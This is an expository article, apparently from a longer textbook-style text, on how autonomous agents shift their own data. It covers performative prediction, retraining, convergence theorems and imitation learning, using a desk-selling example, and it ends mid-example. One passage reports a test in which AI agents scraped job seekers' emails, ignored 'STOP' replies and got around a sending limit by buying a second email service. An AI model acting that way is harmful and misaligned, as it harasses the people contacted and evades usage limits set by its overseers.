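# Autonomous agents whose own actions push their environment off distribution

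## How an agent's actions change the data it meets later

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions, observes what follows and chooses again, without a person deciding each step. Some agents hardly affect their surroundings. For example, a program that points a telescope has no effect on the stars. But when an agent buys, sells, sets prices or sends messages, customers and competitors respond, and their responses become its next observations. Its own actions can therefore create conditions that its past data never covered.

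Agents of this sort already do business with real money. Replit (2026) announced in November that its agent, which builds software for people starting businesses, can also run Google Ads for them, as well as find prospects and fill in details about sales leads. The owner controls the spending. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that began on November 30, 2026, AI models thought up businesses and ran them for profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money and that all 12 of their sales came from real people who clicked on Google Ads.

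### One bad week for a small seller

Suppose an agent runs sales for a small shop that sells standing desks to offices. It buys search ads, works through a list of sales leads by email, and sets the price of the desks. In one week, the share of leads who reply falls from 6% to 3%, the cost of an ad click rises from $1.50 to $2.10, and the shop's main rival cuts the price of its desk from $420 to $390. Each of these changes could be a result of the agent's own actions or of something else.

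An agent that emails sales leads may get fewer replies because of its own actions. It may have written to its most promising leads first, so that only weak ones remain, or sent a third message to people who had ignored two. More email would then make things worse, and the agent should leave these people alone and look for new leads. But replies may also have dropped because it was a holiday week and half the offices were empty. In that case the list and the message are both fine, and the agent should wait a week and carry on rather than scrap a campaign that was working.

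The cost per click works differently, because search engines sell ad space by auction and the shop's own bids help to set what it pays. An agent that raised its bids on Monday may be paying more on Friday for clicks it would have won anyway, in which case it can lower the bids and save most of the extra money. If the cost rose because new advertisers arrived, lower bids will lose the clicks, and the agent has to decide whether a click is worth $2.10 or the budget should go elsewhere.

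The rival may have cut its price in response to a discount that the agent offered the week before. Another discount would then invite another cut, and both shops would end up selling cheaper desks. Or the rival may be clearing out an old model, regardless of what the agent charges. Such a cut ends when the stock runs out, and the agent can match it or wait for it to end without starting a price war.

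Errors in the two directions have different consequences. An agent that attributes a holiday's effects to itself gives up a good policy for nothing, but it does so once, and the next ordinary week may correct the mistake. An agent that attributes its own effects to the market has no reason to stop producing them, so the damage can grow. These errors are easy to make because a single explanation can account for everything that happened in the week. A seasonal sale would empty offices, draw in advertisers and push rivals to cut prices. The agent could change the three numbers on its dashboard in the same way by sending too many emails, raising its bids and offering a discount in a single week.

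### What counts as self-caused

*Agent* covers everything from a simple bidding program to a system built on a language model. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define the language-model kind more narrowly, as a system that takes a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan. Under their definition, the agent repeats this cycle, and people check it much less often than it acts. Infrequent checks matter here because an agent can send hundreds of emails before anyone looks.

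A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed. "Email every lead each Monday until it replies" is a policy, and each email is an action. A *distribution* describes how often each kind of observation occurs. Observations here include which leads are on the list, what they do when an email arrives, and what clicks cost. Data are *off distribution* when they are unlike the data that the agent, or the model it relies on, learned from. If the desk agent learned from leads who had received one message each, a list of people who have received four is off distribution, and the agent's old estimate of the reply rate is weak evidence of how often they will reply.

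The standard model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of moving from one state of the world to another depend on the current state and the agent's action, but not on the policy behind the action. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that deployment breaks this assumption, because people, institutions and other algorithms observe the policy and adapt to it. They call the result endogenous non-stationarity. They also argue that an agent's success makes the problem worse, because the harder it exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change the behavior that produced the pattern.

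Their definition covers only changes that arise because other parties adapt. It excludes an exhausted list of leads, since a list can run out without anyone changing their behavior. A broader definition suits the desk agent better, in which a shift is *self-caused* to the extent that it would be absent under another policy. An *outside shift* is a change in the data that would have happened whatever the agent did. Researchers usually call self-caused shifts "endogenous" or "performative" and outside shifts "exogenous" or "intrinsic".

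For a single number, such as the reply rate, the definition comes down to a subtraction. Write m₁ for last week's rate, m₂(π) for this week's rate under the policy π that the agent followed, and m₂(π′) for the rate it would have seen this week under some other policy π′. Then

m₂(π) − m₁ = [m₂(π) − m₂(π′)] + [m₂(π′) − m₁].

The first bracket is the self-caused part of the change and the second is the outside part. Suppose the reply rate fell from 6% to 3%, but would have fallen only to 5% without the third message. Then the agent caused two of the three lost points, and the holiday caused the other. The two parts can also cancel. If good conditions for desk buying would have raised the reply rate to 8% but overmailing pulled it back to 6%, the agent sees no change, even though overmailing still lowered the rate by two points.

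Mixtures like this are common. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter and colleagues separate drift caused by a model's own predictions from drift with other sources, and they note that a data stream may contain both. Zaichyk (2025) models the mixture mathematically in *Learning under Distributional Drift*. In this model, the next state of the environment depends on the current state, the learner's action and outside influences. A running total, the "drift budget", adds an outside part and a policy-sensitive part at every step. Both parts are distances between distributions, which cannot be negative, so movements in opposite directions add up in this budget, whereas they would cancel in the subtraction above.

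A claim that a shift is self-caused is incomplete until it names the alternative policy used for comparison. Doing nothing can be a poor choice of alternative for an agent in the middle of a job. If the desk agent went silent, orders would go unanswered and customers would complain, so almost any conduct would look good by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues met this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), where they measured an agent's side effects against what would happen if it took no action. They suggested that "following the road" would be a better baseline for a driving agent, but found it hard to define such a baseline for tasks in general. For the desk agent, the useful comparison is normally the policy it might actually switch to, such as sending one fewer email, using last week's bids or offering no discount.

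Sometimes it is clear without a comparison that an agent's actions changed the data it later met. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each had 72 hours, $300 and an instruction to make as much money as they could. One agent, running on the model Grok 4.5, collected 373 email addresses from a public thread for job seekers on the forum Hacker News and offered their owners a résumé service. People wrote back "STOP", and one started a public thread about the emails, which were arriving about three times a day. Another agent, running on Qwen 3.8, hit the sending limit of its email service, bought a subscription to a second service and sent 113 more messages, until that account was temporarily blocked. Bottleneck Labs ran no comparison group, but it hardly needed one for these events, because people would not have complained about the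 emails if the agent had not sent them. It is harder to tell whether an agent caused its reply rate to halve, because reply rates change for many reasons and the agent cannot observe what would have happened if it had acted differently. Randomized tests, in which chance picks some of the agent's actions, are one way to estimate this.

### A price cut that was coming anyway

It is harder to tell whether the desk agent caused a price cut when the rival had already planned one. For example, the rival has decided to cut its price from $420 to $390 on June 15. On June 1 the agent launches a discount. The rival notices and makes its cut on June 8, a week early.

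Philosophers have long debated a version of this puzzle. Counterfactual theories of causation start from the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). By that definition, if the rival's price cut is treated as a single event, the discount did not cause it, because the cut was coming anyway. Yet the discount plainly set it off on June 8. According to the same entry, decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind. David Lewis, the philosopher most associated with the approach, later proposed a theory that compares versions of an event that differ in their exact time and manner, as Jovanovic (2025) explains in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*. Under this theory, the discount influenced the price cut because it changed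 the timing.

The desk agent needs to know the rival's price on each date with and without the discount, rather than whether the event as a whole was self-caused. From June 8 to June 14, the price is $390 and would have been $420 without the discount, so the agent caused the full $30 difference. From June 15, the price would be $390 either way, so the cut is an outside shift. The lower price lasts for 23 days in June, and the agent caused the first seven. If the discount had also led the rival to cut further, to $380, $10 of the difference would still be self-caused from June 15 on.

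What the agent does on June 9 depends on what it thinks caused the rival's price cut. If it attributes the cut entirely to its own discount, it may withdraw the discount in the hope that the rival will return to $420, which would restore the old price for six days at most. If it attributes the cut entirely to outside causes, it will record that the discount had no effect on the rival's price, and it will be too ready to offer the next one. Some effects may also last beyond the planned date. A customer who bought from the rival on June 10, but would have bought from the shop at the old prices, is still a lost customer in July.

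I have assumed knowledge of the rival's plan, which the agent would not have.

In the agent's records, a discount on June 1 appears to have caused a cut on June 8, and the sales data from June 15 onward would not show otherwise.

### Who arrives, and what they do

A shift can change which cases reach the agent or how a given case turns out. Suppose the desk agent starts advertising the word "cheap". Before, 70% of visitors were office managers, who buy 5% of the time, and 30% were bargain hunters, who buy 1% of the time, so 3.8% of all visitors bought. Afterwards, 40% are office managers and 60% are bargain hunters, so only 2.6% buy. Each group still buys at the same rate, but the agent has changed who visits, which is called a *covariate shift* in machine learning.

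With the third email, the people on the list are the same as before, but each is less likely to reply. This change in the link between a case and its outcome is a *concept shift*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both kinds of shift. A system that sorts patients by urgency may change which patients arrive and when, while the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. A model that predicts which discharged patients will return may prompt follow-up care that keeps them at home, so the same kind of patient now has a different outcome.

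The two changes also need different remedies. After the change of ad, the agent's estimates for office managers and bargain hunters still hold, and it only has to recount how many of each type visit. After the third email, the estimates are wrong. But an agent that doesn't record each visitor's type sees only a fall from 3.8% to 2.6%, and it may conclude that everyone has lost interest in desks.

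### Loops that confirm a forecast and loops that defeat it

When an agent acts on a forecast, the action can make the forecast come true or make it fail. In a self-fulfilling loop, the desk agent predicts that small law firms will not buy, so it never follows up with them. Few of them buy, and the new data match the prediction. In a self-defeating loop, the agent predicts that clicks on "office desk" will stay cheap, moves its whole budget there, and drives up the price. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, so the road fills up.

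The idea is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that prompts new behavior that makes it come true, a definition quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024). In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past economic data are a poor guide to policy because any new policy changes them, as Hardt and Recht recount in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The machine-learning version dates from *Performative Prediction* (2020), in which Perdomo and colleagues used a *distribution map*, a function from each deployed model to the data that result.

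The self-defeating loop is the easier one for the desk agent to catch because it produces a visible error. The agent expected clicks to cost $1.50, and they cost $2.10. With the law firms, the forecast scores well every week, so the agent would discover its mistake only by sending some follow-ups that it predicts will waste money.

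## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast that changes its own target can still be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern denied this for economics in 1928, arguing that a forecast with enough authority and reach would set off new economic activity that would invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued against this view. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell their counterargument in modern terms.

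The desk agent's forecast of what an ad click will cost can be exactly right even though the forecast affects the cost. In the self-defeating loop described earlier, a forecast of $1.50 led to a cost of $2.10. If the agent forecasts $2.50 instead, it holds back and pays $1.70. The first forecast is too low and the second too high, so if the cost changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast in between must be exactly right. If the cost falls along a straight line, that forecast is about $1.93. More generally, let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows the forecast ŷ, where both lie between 0 and 1. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or more at ŷ = 0 and zero or less at ŷ = 1, so if R is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere. A forecast for which R(ŷ) = ŷ is called a *fixed point* of R.

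The argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no way to find it. Such a forecast is also not always worth having. For an agent that buys clicks, getting them cheaply matters more than forecasting accurately.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues posed the same problem for models that learn from data. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that a model θ produces, and call D the distribution map. The parameter θ stands for whatever the agent can set, such as the weights of a neural network or, in the simplest case, a single price. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model on a piece of data z, and lower scores are better. A seller, for example, can use the negative of its revenue as the loss.

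The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)],

where E_{z∼D(θ)} is the average over data from D(θ). In ordinary machine learning the data come from one fixed distribution, so a change of θ changes only the score. Here it changes the data as well.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

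θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(z; θ)],

where argmin picks the θ that gives the smallest value. To check for stability, the agent compares all models on the data it has now. To check for optimality, it would have to compare each model on the data which that model would produce.

Developers commonly respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again on the data that arrived under the last one. As a rule for getting from one model to the next, this is

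θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(z; θ)].

A stable model is a fixed point of this rule, because retraining returns the same model.

### A desk price that changes its own demand

Suppose the desk agent sells z − p desks a week, where p is the price in hundreds of dollars and z is a demand level that the agent estimates from recent sales. For example, if it averages 7.2 sales a week at $200, it infers that z = 9.2. Ignoring what the desks cost, the shop earns p(z − p) hundred dollars a week. If z were fixed, the best price would be z/2. But a high price gives the shop a reputation for being expensive, so fewer people visit. Suppose the true demand level is z = 10 − 0.4p.

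An agent that starts at a price of $200 finds z = 9.2, retrains, and raises its price to $460. At that price z falls to 8.16, so the agent lowers its price to $408. The next two rounds of retraining move the price to $418 and then $416, and it eventually settles at about $417, where revenue is $1,736 a week.

To find the optimum, the agent has to account for how demand responds to price before it chooses one. Revenue is then p(10 − 0.4p − p) = p(10 − 1.4p), which peaks at 17.86 when p = 10/2.8 = 3.57. By retraining instead, the agent loses about $50 a week, or 3% of its revenue.

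The agent would not notice the loss in its data. At $417, it would infer a demand level of 8.33 from its sales, and the best price for that level is $417. At the optimal price of $357, it would infer a level of 8.57 and calculate that charging $429 would earn it $1,837 a week. But demand would drop at that price, and the agent would earn $1,714, less than the $1,786 it earned at $357. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the model.

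### When retraining converges

The price settled because each retraining removed most of the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition, involving three constants, under which retraining settles in this way.

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. When the model changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε units. This movement is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. In the desk example, a change of 1 in the price moves the demand level by 0.4, so ε = 0.4.

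*Strong convexity*, γ, measures the curvature of the loss. When the model changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at least γ, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model. The desk agent's loss, p² − pz, has slope 2p − z in the price p. Raising p by 1 raises this slope by 2, so γ = 2.

*Smoothness*, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope changes when the data change by one unit. If the slope is 2p − z, changing z by 1 changes the slope by 1, so β = 1.

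The theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. To see why, change the deployed model by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of θ, the best model on the new data is at most εβ/γ units from the best model on the old data. If this ratio is below one, retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and the distance to the stable model shrinks at least this fast:

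‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

In the desk example, γ/β = 2 and ε = 0.4, so the condition holds and the ratio is 0.2. The price starts $217 from the stable price and is $43 away after the first retraining and $9 away after the second.

Perdomo and colleagues define β more strictly, as a limit on how much the slope changes with the model as well as the data. That would make β = 2 here and lower the threshold from 2 to 1. But their proof requires only the limit for the data, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, state the theorem in that form. Retraining passes the test in this example under either definition.

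Now suppose customers react more strongly, so that z = 10 − 2.5p. Then ε = 2.5, which is above the threshold under both definitions. A stable price still exists, at 2.22, but each retraining overshoots it by 1.25 times the previous error. Starting from p = 2, the agent sets prices of 2.5, 1.875, 2.66, 1.68 and 2.90. At the last price, $290, the formula gives a negative number of desks, so the shop sells nothing.

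### Why retraining can fail

Retraining can fail even when the response is weak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear, so γ = 0 and the best model always lies at one end of the allowed range. However weak the response, retraining then jumps from end to end forever unless it starts at the stable point. An agent that puts its whole ad budget on whichever of two keywords was cheaper last week could switch back and forth in the same way, because its spending makes that keyword the more expensive one.

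In another of their examples, the response has a jump, and no stable model exists. In a version for the desk agent, the agent forecasts one probability of buying for all its leads and phones them only if the forecast is below 50%. Everyone it phones buys a desk, and nobody else does. After a forecast of 0%, everyone buys, so the agent retrains and forecasts 100%. Then nobody buys, and it retrains to 0%. Simon's argument does not help here because the share of leads who buy jumps from 100% to 0% when the forecast reaches 50%, without taking any value in between.

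Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model must exist if the response has no jumps, the loss is convex and the set of allowed models is closed and bounded. But in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that when the ratio εβ/γ is above one, finding a stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method. This is true even when the ratio is only slightly above one, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

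The desk example has this form. With one price, the stable point is easy to find by solving p = (10 − 2.5p)/2. The hard cases involve many prices, where each price can affect the demand for every other product.

### Stability without a single model

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by no longer requiring a single model. Its result concerns *online algorithms*, which choose a model, observe the data that follow and choose again. The *regret* of such an algorithm after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same data. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero.

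Many standard algorithms have sublinear regret when the loss is convex. One is gradient descent, which moves the model a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. These guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the data. Customers who respond to a price also act after seeing it, so the guarantees cover them however they respond, even if ε is large or the map has jumps.

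Farina and Perdomo consider a mixture that, each time a model is needed, picks one of the models θ₁, …, θ_T that the algorithm has used, each with equal probability. They prove that this mixture is performatively stable up to an error of regret divided by T, meaning that no single model would have done better by more than that error on the data the mixture produces. The proof splits the error into the average regret and the difference between the observed losses and the expected losses under each D(θ_t). This difference averages to zero because the algorithm fixes each model before the data arrive.

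So the algorithm converges only in the sense that the mixture becomes stable. The models may keep changing, and the last one need not be stable. In the phone example, no single forecast is stable, but the agent can approach a stable mixture by fitting its forecast to all past data instead of only the latest round. This version of retraining has sublinear regret when the loss is strongly convex. Starting from 60%, the forecasts go to 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and 50%, and close in on 50%. The agent phones its leads in every other round, so about half of them buy over time, and no fixed forecast would have fitted those data much better than the mixture did.

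The same change ends the swings in the second price example. When the agent fits the demand level to all its past sales, its price goes from $200 to $250, $219, $221 and then $222, where it stays. But the shop earns only $494 a week at $222, compared with $600 at the starting price, and it could earn $714 by charging $143. Regret does not measure this loss, because it compares prices on the same data and ignores how another price would have changed demand. Farina and Perdomo point out that in the worst case a stable solution can have the highest performative risk.

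The theorem also covers several learners who share a market, provided each uses an algorithm with sublinear regret. Earlier convergence results for this setting needed a condition on the combined strength of the learners' effects, and that condition became harder to meet with each additional learner.

The main limit on a shop using these methods is the number of prices it has to try, since each price must stay up long enough for customers to respond. Farina and Perdomo's paper on deployments gives a similar example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. With gradient descent, getting a mixture ten times closer to stable takes at least about ten times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo found a method that needs only a fixed number of extra deployments per model parameter for the same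 improvement, by repeatedly cutting away part of the space of possible models. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most one, the agent can average the models in the mixture and use the result as a single stable model.

### Searching for the optimum

Finding the best price takes information that retraining never uses. If the price rises slightly, revenue changes at the rate

(z − 2p) + p · (dz/dp),

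where dz/dp is the change in the demand level per unit of price. Retraining sets the first bracket to zero and ignores the rest. At the stable price of $417, the ignored term is 4.17 × (−0.4) = −1.67, so the agent would earn more by charging less. But to know this it needs an estimate of dz/dp, and it cannot get one from sales at a single price. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, describe methods that estimate this second term for models with many parameters.

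The simplest approach is to try a nearby price and compare. At $407 the agent would earn $1,751 a week, $15 more than at $417. Since the shop sells about four desks a week, one extra sale would outweigh this difference, and the agent might need many weeks to detect it. Searching in small steps can also miss the best price. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the performative risk can be concave, with its lowest points at the ends of the range, even when retraining converges. In that case, small steps lead to whichever end is downhill from the starting point, even if the other end is better.

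Broader searches use what the agent learns from each deployment to rule out distant options. Suppose the agent charges $400, finds a demand level of 8.4 and earns $1,760 a week. At the same demand level, a price of $100 would bring in $740. If the agent knows that ε is at most 0.4, it knows that a $300 cut can raise the demand level by at most 1.2, which would add $120. It can therefore reject the $100 price without trying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such bounds. The search becomes slow when the model has many parameters, because it has many more combinations to rule out.

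Another option is to estimate the distribution map itself. The desk agent already has the data to do this. While retraining, it saw a demand level of 9.2 at $200 and 8.16 at $460. A straight line through these points is z = 10 − 0.4p, which gives the optimal price of $357. The agent could have calculated this after its second price, but retraining used only the latest data.

This shortcut works only if the response is a straight line and nothing else changed demand between the two prices. Lin and Zrnic, whose analysis Kehrenberg and colleagues summarize, separate the resulting error into a part due to too little data and a part due to choosing the wrong form for the map. More data reduce only the first part. Even so, they find that assuming a roughly correct form can outperform a search that assumes none when data are scarce, as they usually are for a small seller.

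When an agent knows the form and strength of the effect in advance, it may not need to deploy anything to find a good model. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, proved this for yes-or-no predictions that change the probability of an outcome in a known, linear way. Suppose the desk agent stops following up with leads it marks as unlikely to buy, and this halves their chance of buying. The agent tests a rule on old records, where the rule marks 60 of 100 leads as unlikely. Six of those 60 bought a desk, so the rule made 6 mistakes in this group. Once the follow-ups stop, the agent should expect 3. It can correct the score of every candidate rule in this way and choose the one with the lowest performative risk.

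The method depends on knowing that the effect is a halving. Kirev and colleagues extend it to effects that are known approximately, but they prove that no method can work from old data alone if the shift could be anything. An agent that doesn't know the effect has to learn it from what happened after its own forecasts, and some randomness in those forecasts makes this much easier. If a fixed rule gives the same kind of lead the same forecast, the agent may have no record of a similar lead that received a different forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that a continuous forecasting rule without randomness does not, in general, allow the agent to recover the effect.

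### Are smooth, memoryless maps realistic?

The classic theorem on retraining assumes that similar models lead to similar data. Farina and Perdomo call restrictions of this kind "patently false in practice", because people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Doctors may treat patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level. Wisconsin public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff. A desk seller could run into the same problem if its customers filter search results at $400, since many would never see a desk that costs $401.

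A threshold matters more when many buyers share it. If every buyer has a different limit, total demand falls gradually as the price rises, even though each buyer decides suddenly. But if thousands of buyers use the same search filter, total demand jumps when the price crosses the filter's limit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that models of perfectly rational individuals predict sharp jumps that often do not match real behavior.

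The results on mixtures answer this objection because they allow any number of jumps, but the agent has to accept a weaker kind of stability and keep choosing among several models at random. Another way to answer it is to keep a single model and measure changes in its predictions instead of its parameters. Customers rarely know a model's parameters, and two neural networks with different weights can give identical predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Mofakhami and colleagues in which the data depend on the model's predictions. Retraining still converges under the conditions in that work, which are also easier for neural networks to meet.

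The standard map also has no memory. It treats each model as if it were the first deployed, and assumes that everyone has finished reacting before the agent collects its data. Drivers may adjust to a new route planner within hours, but loan applicants can take years to learn how a bank's model works. If the shop's reputation takes months to change and the agent retrains every week, the agent sets each price using data from customers who are still reacting to earlier prices. Researchers have extended the theory to environments with memory, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends it to data that mix a model's own effects with outside drift.

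There is little evidence about which assumptions hold in real markets. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Recording one would mean deploying many models and observing the response to each, which could be expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead add a simulated response to real data. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, used real credit records but wrote the rule for how applicants changed their details. Such experiments can confirm that an algorithm behaves as the theory predicts, but they can't measure how strongly real customers respond.

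An agent's price history can still help it judge whether retraining will settle. In the first desk example, each price change was a fifth the size of the one before, while in the second it was 1.25 times as large. If the changes keep growing from one retraining to the next, customers are probably responding too strongly for retraining to settle, unless something else is also moving demand.

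## Unfamiliar states, missing information and environments that depend on the policy

Performative prediction treats each deployment as one choice followed by one batch of data, but the desk agent makes a long series of choices, each of which affects what it faces next. A high bid on Monday leaves less money for Tuesday. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent making such a series of choices can learn from rewards what to do in each state. Researchers in this field use "distribution shift" and "non-stationarity" for very different problems, and the desk agent could meet all of them in a single month.

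Suppose the agent overbids early in the month and runs out of money, which never happened in the records it learned from. The ad auction works as it always did, but the agent needs experience of an empty budget. Next, suppose desks stop selling at full price because customers remember last week's discount. The agent doesn't record past discounts, so it sees fewer sales at the same price. Adding past discounts to its records would explain the drop. Finally, suppose the agent gives 10% off to anyone who leaves a desk in the online basket for two days. Customers work this out, and more of them leave desks in their baskets. In this case, the agent has to consider how customers would respond to each rule it might adopt.

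### What reinforcement learning counts as a shift

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) try to organize these terms in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split each step of an agent's work into five parts: the starting state, how the agent observes that state, how its policy turns into an executed action, how the state then changes, and what reward follows. A shift occurs only when the mechanism behind one of these parts changes, which can happen between training and use, during use, or both.

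By this standard, an empty budget is not a shift, because the agent reached a new state under the same rules. Obstacles that move one square per step under a fixed rule are not a shift either, even though the scene looks different every time. It is a shift if they start moving two squares per step, because the rule has changed. The empty budget is still off distribution for the desk agent, and the agent still caused it, since a more careful policy would have avoided it.

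The scheme describes what changed and when, but not who caused the change. A fall in the reward from selling a desk goes into the same category whether the agent or a new competitor caused it. The scheme is more useful for judging claims of robustness. No single method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and small grid tests that Wibowo and colleagues examined, so a method that works after a change in camera angle may still fail when rewards change.

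### How one mistake leads to more

The effect of unfamiliar states is clearest in agents that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the desk agent learns to run the ad account from the records of the shop's owner, who managed it well for years. On days like those in her records, the agent chooses differently from her with probability ε, averaged over T days. (This ε is an error rate, not the sensitivity of the previous section.) Each day has a loss between 0, for a good day, and 1, for a wasted one.

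Until its first mistake, the agent is in the same states as the owner would have been. If ε_t is its error rate on day t of her records, the chance that its first mistake falls on day t is therefore at most ε_t. In the worst case the agent never recovers, and that day and all later ones are wasted, which makes T − t + 1 days. The expected extra cost is then at most

Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = εT².

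Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 wasted days. An agent reaches this bound if it has a 10% chance of a mistake on day one and none afterwards, which averages 0.1% a day. It then wastes all 100 days one time in ten. If the risk is the same every day, the expected loss is about 4.9 days. An agent that recovered from each mistake by the next day would lose only εT = 0.1 days.

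Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cover the cases in between. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the owner takes over straight afterwards. If the agent runs the account for some number of days and the owner runs it for the rest, each extra day under the agent adds at most u times the chance that it picks a different action from hers that day. Over T days, these additions total at most uεT. If the owner would need three days to repair a mistake, u is 3 and the loss is at most 0.3 days.

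But in this bound, ε is the error rate in the states the agent itself reaches. An agent that errs on 0.1% of the owner's days might err on half the days when its budget is empty, because her records contain no such days. More of her records would not help, since she would keep avoiding an empty budget.

### Collecting data where the agent goes wrong

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), gets the missing examples from the agent's own runs. The desk agent first fits a rule to the owner's records and runs the account with it. The owner then reviews the days that followed, including any with an empty budget, and notes what she would have done on each. The agent adds her answers to all the earlier data, fits a new rule and runs the account again. In early rounds the owner can make some of the decisions herself, so that the agent doesn't spend all its time in situations that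 a better rule would never reach.

Fitting to all past data also ended the price swings in the previous section, and the proof again relies on low regret. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to T. As before, the guarantee covers the best rule found, or one chosen at random from all the rules found, and the last rule may be worse.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A program that learned only from a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because those laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and never fell after 15. With an earlier method that blends the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

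In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copying program often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped from some distance away, so the program had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's programs got stuck too, but then learned how to get free. The gain was much smaller on handwritten words, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its guess for one letter to help read the next, but most of its input was the image of the next letter, which the earlier guess could not change.

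DAgger would be harder to use in a shop than in a game, because the desk agent's mistakes cost money and falling off a game's track does not. The method also needs an expert who knows the right action in bad situations, and the owner may not know what to do with a list of leads who have all been sent four emails.

### Small errors in prices and bids

The quadratic bound suits discrete choices, such as whether to send an email, where the agent can match the expert exactly. Prices and bids are continuous, so an agent imitating the expert will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out if left alone. The result applies to imitating agents that always choose the same action in a given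 state and vary it smoothly between states.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The agent cannot tell from the expert's records which system it is in, and a correction that steadies one system pushes the other further off course. The agent could stay safe in both by doing nothing, but then it would no longer be copying the expert. In a simulation of such a system, a standard copying method drifted steadily away from the expert. Doing nothing produced larger errors at first, but it eventually outperformed every learned policy in the test.

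Executing several actions in a row before looking again reduced the drift, probably because the agent then reacted less often to its own errors. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. These worst-case results about control systems such as robots prove that some systems amplify small errors. Whether a market for desks does so would have to be tested. Errors can also build up in a language model, which reads its own earlier text as input.

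### A stable world that looks as if it changed

Suppose customers follow one fixed rule that depends on last week's price. After a full-price week, the shop sells 8 desks at $400. After a discount week, it sells only 5 at that price because some buyers are waiting for another discount. The agent records this week's price and sales but ignores last week's price.

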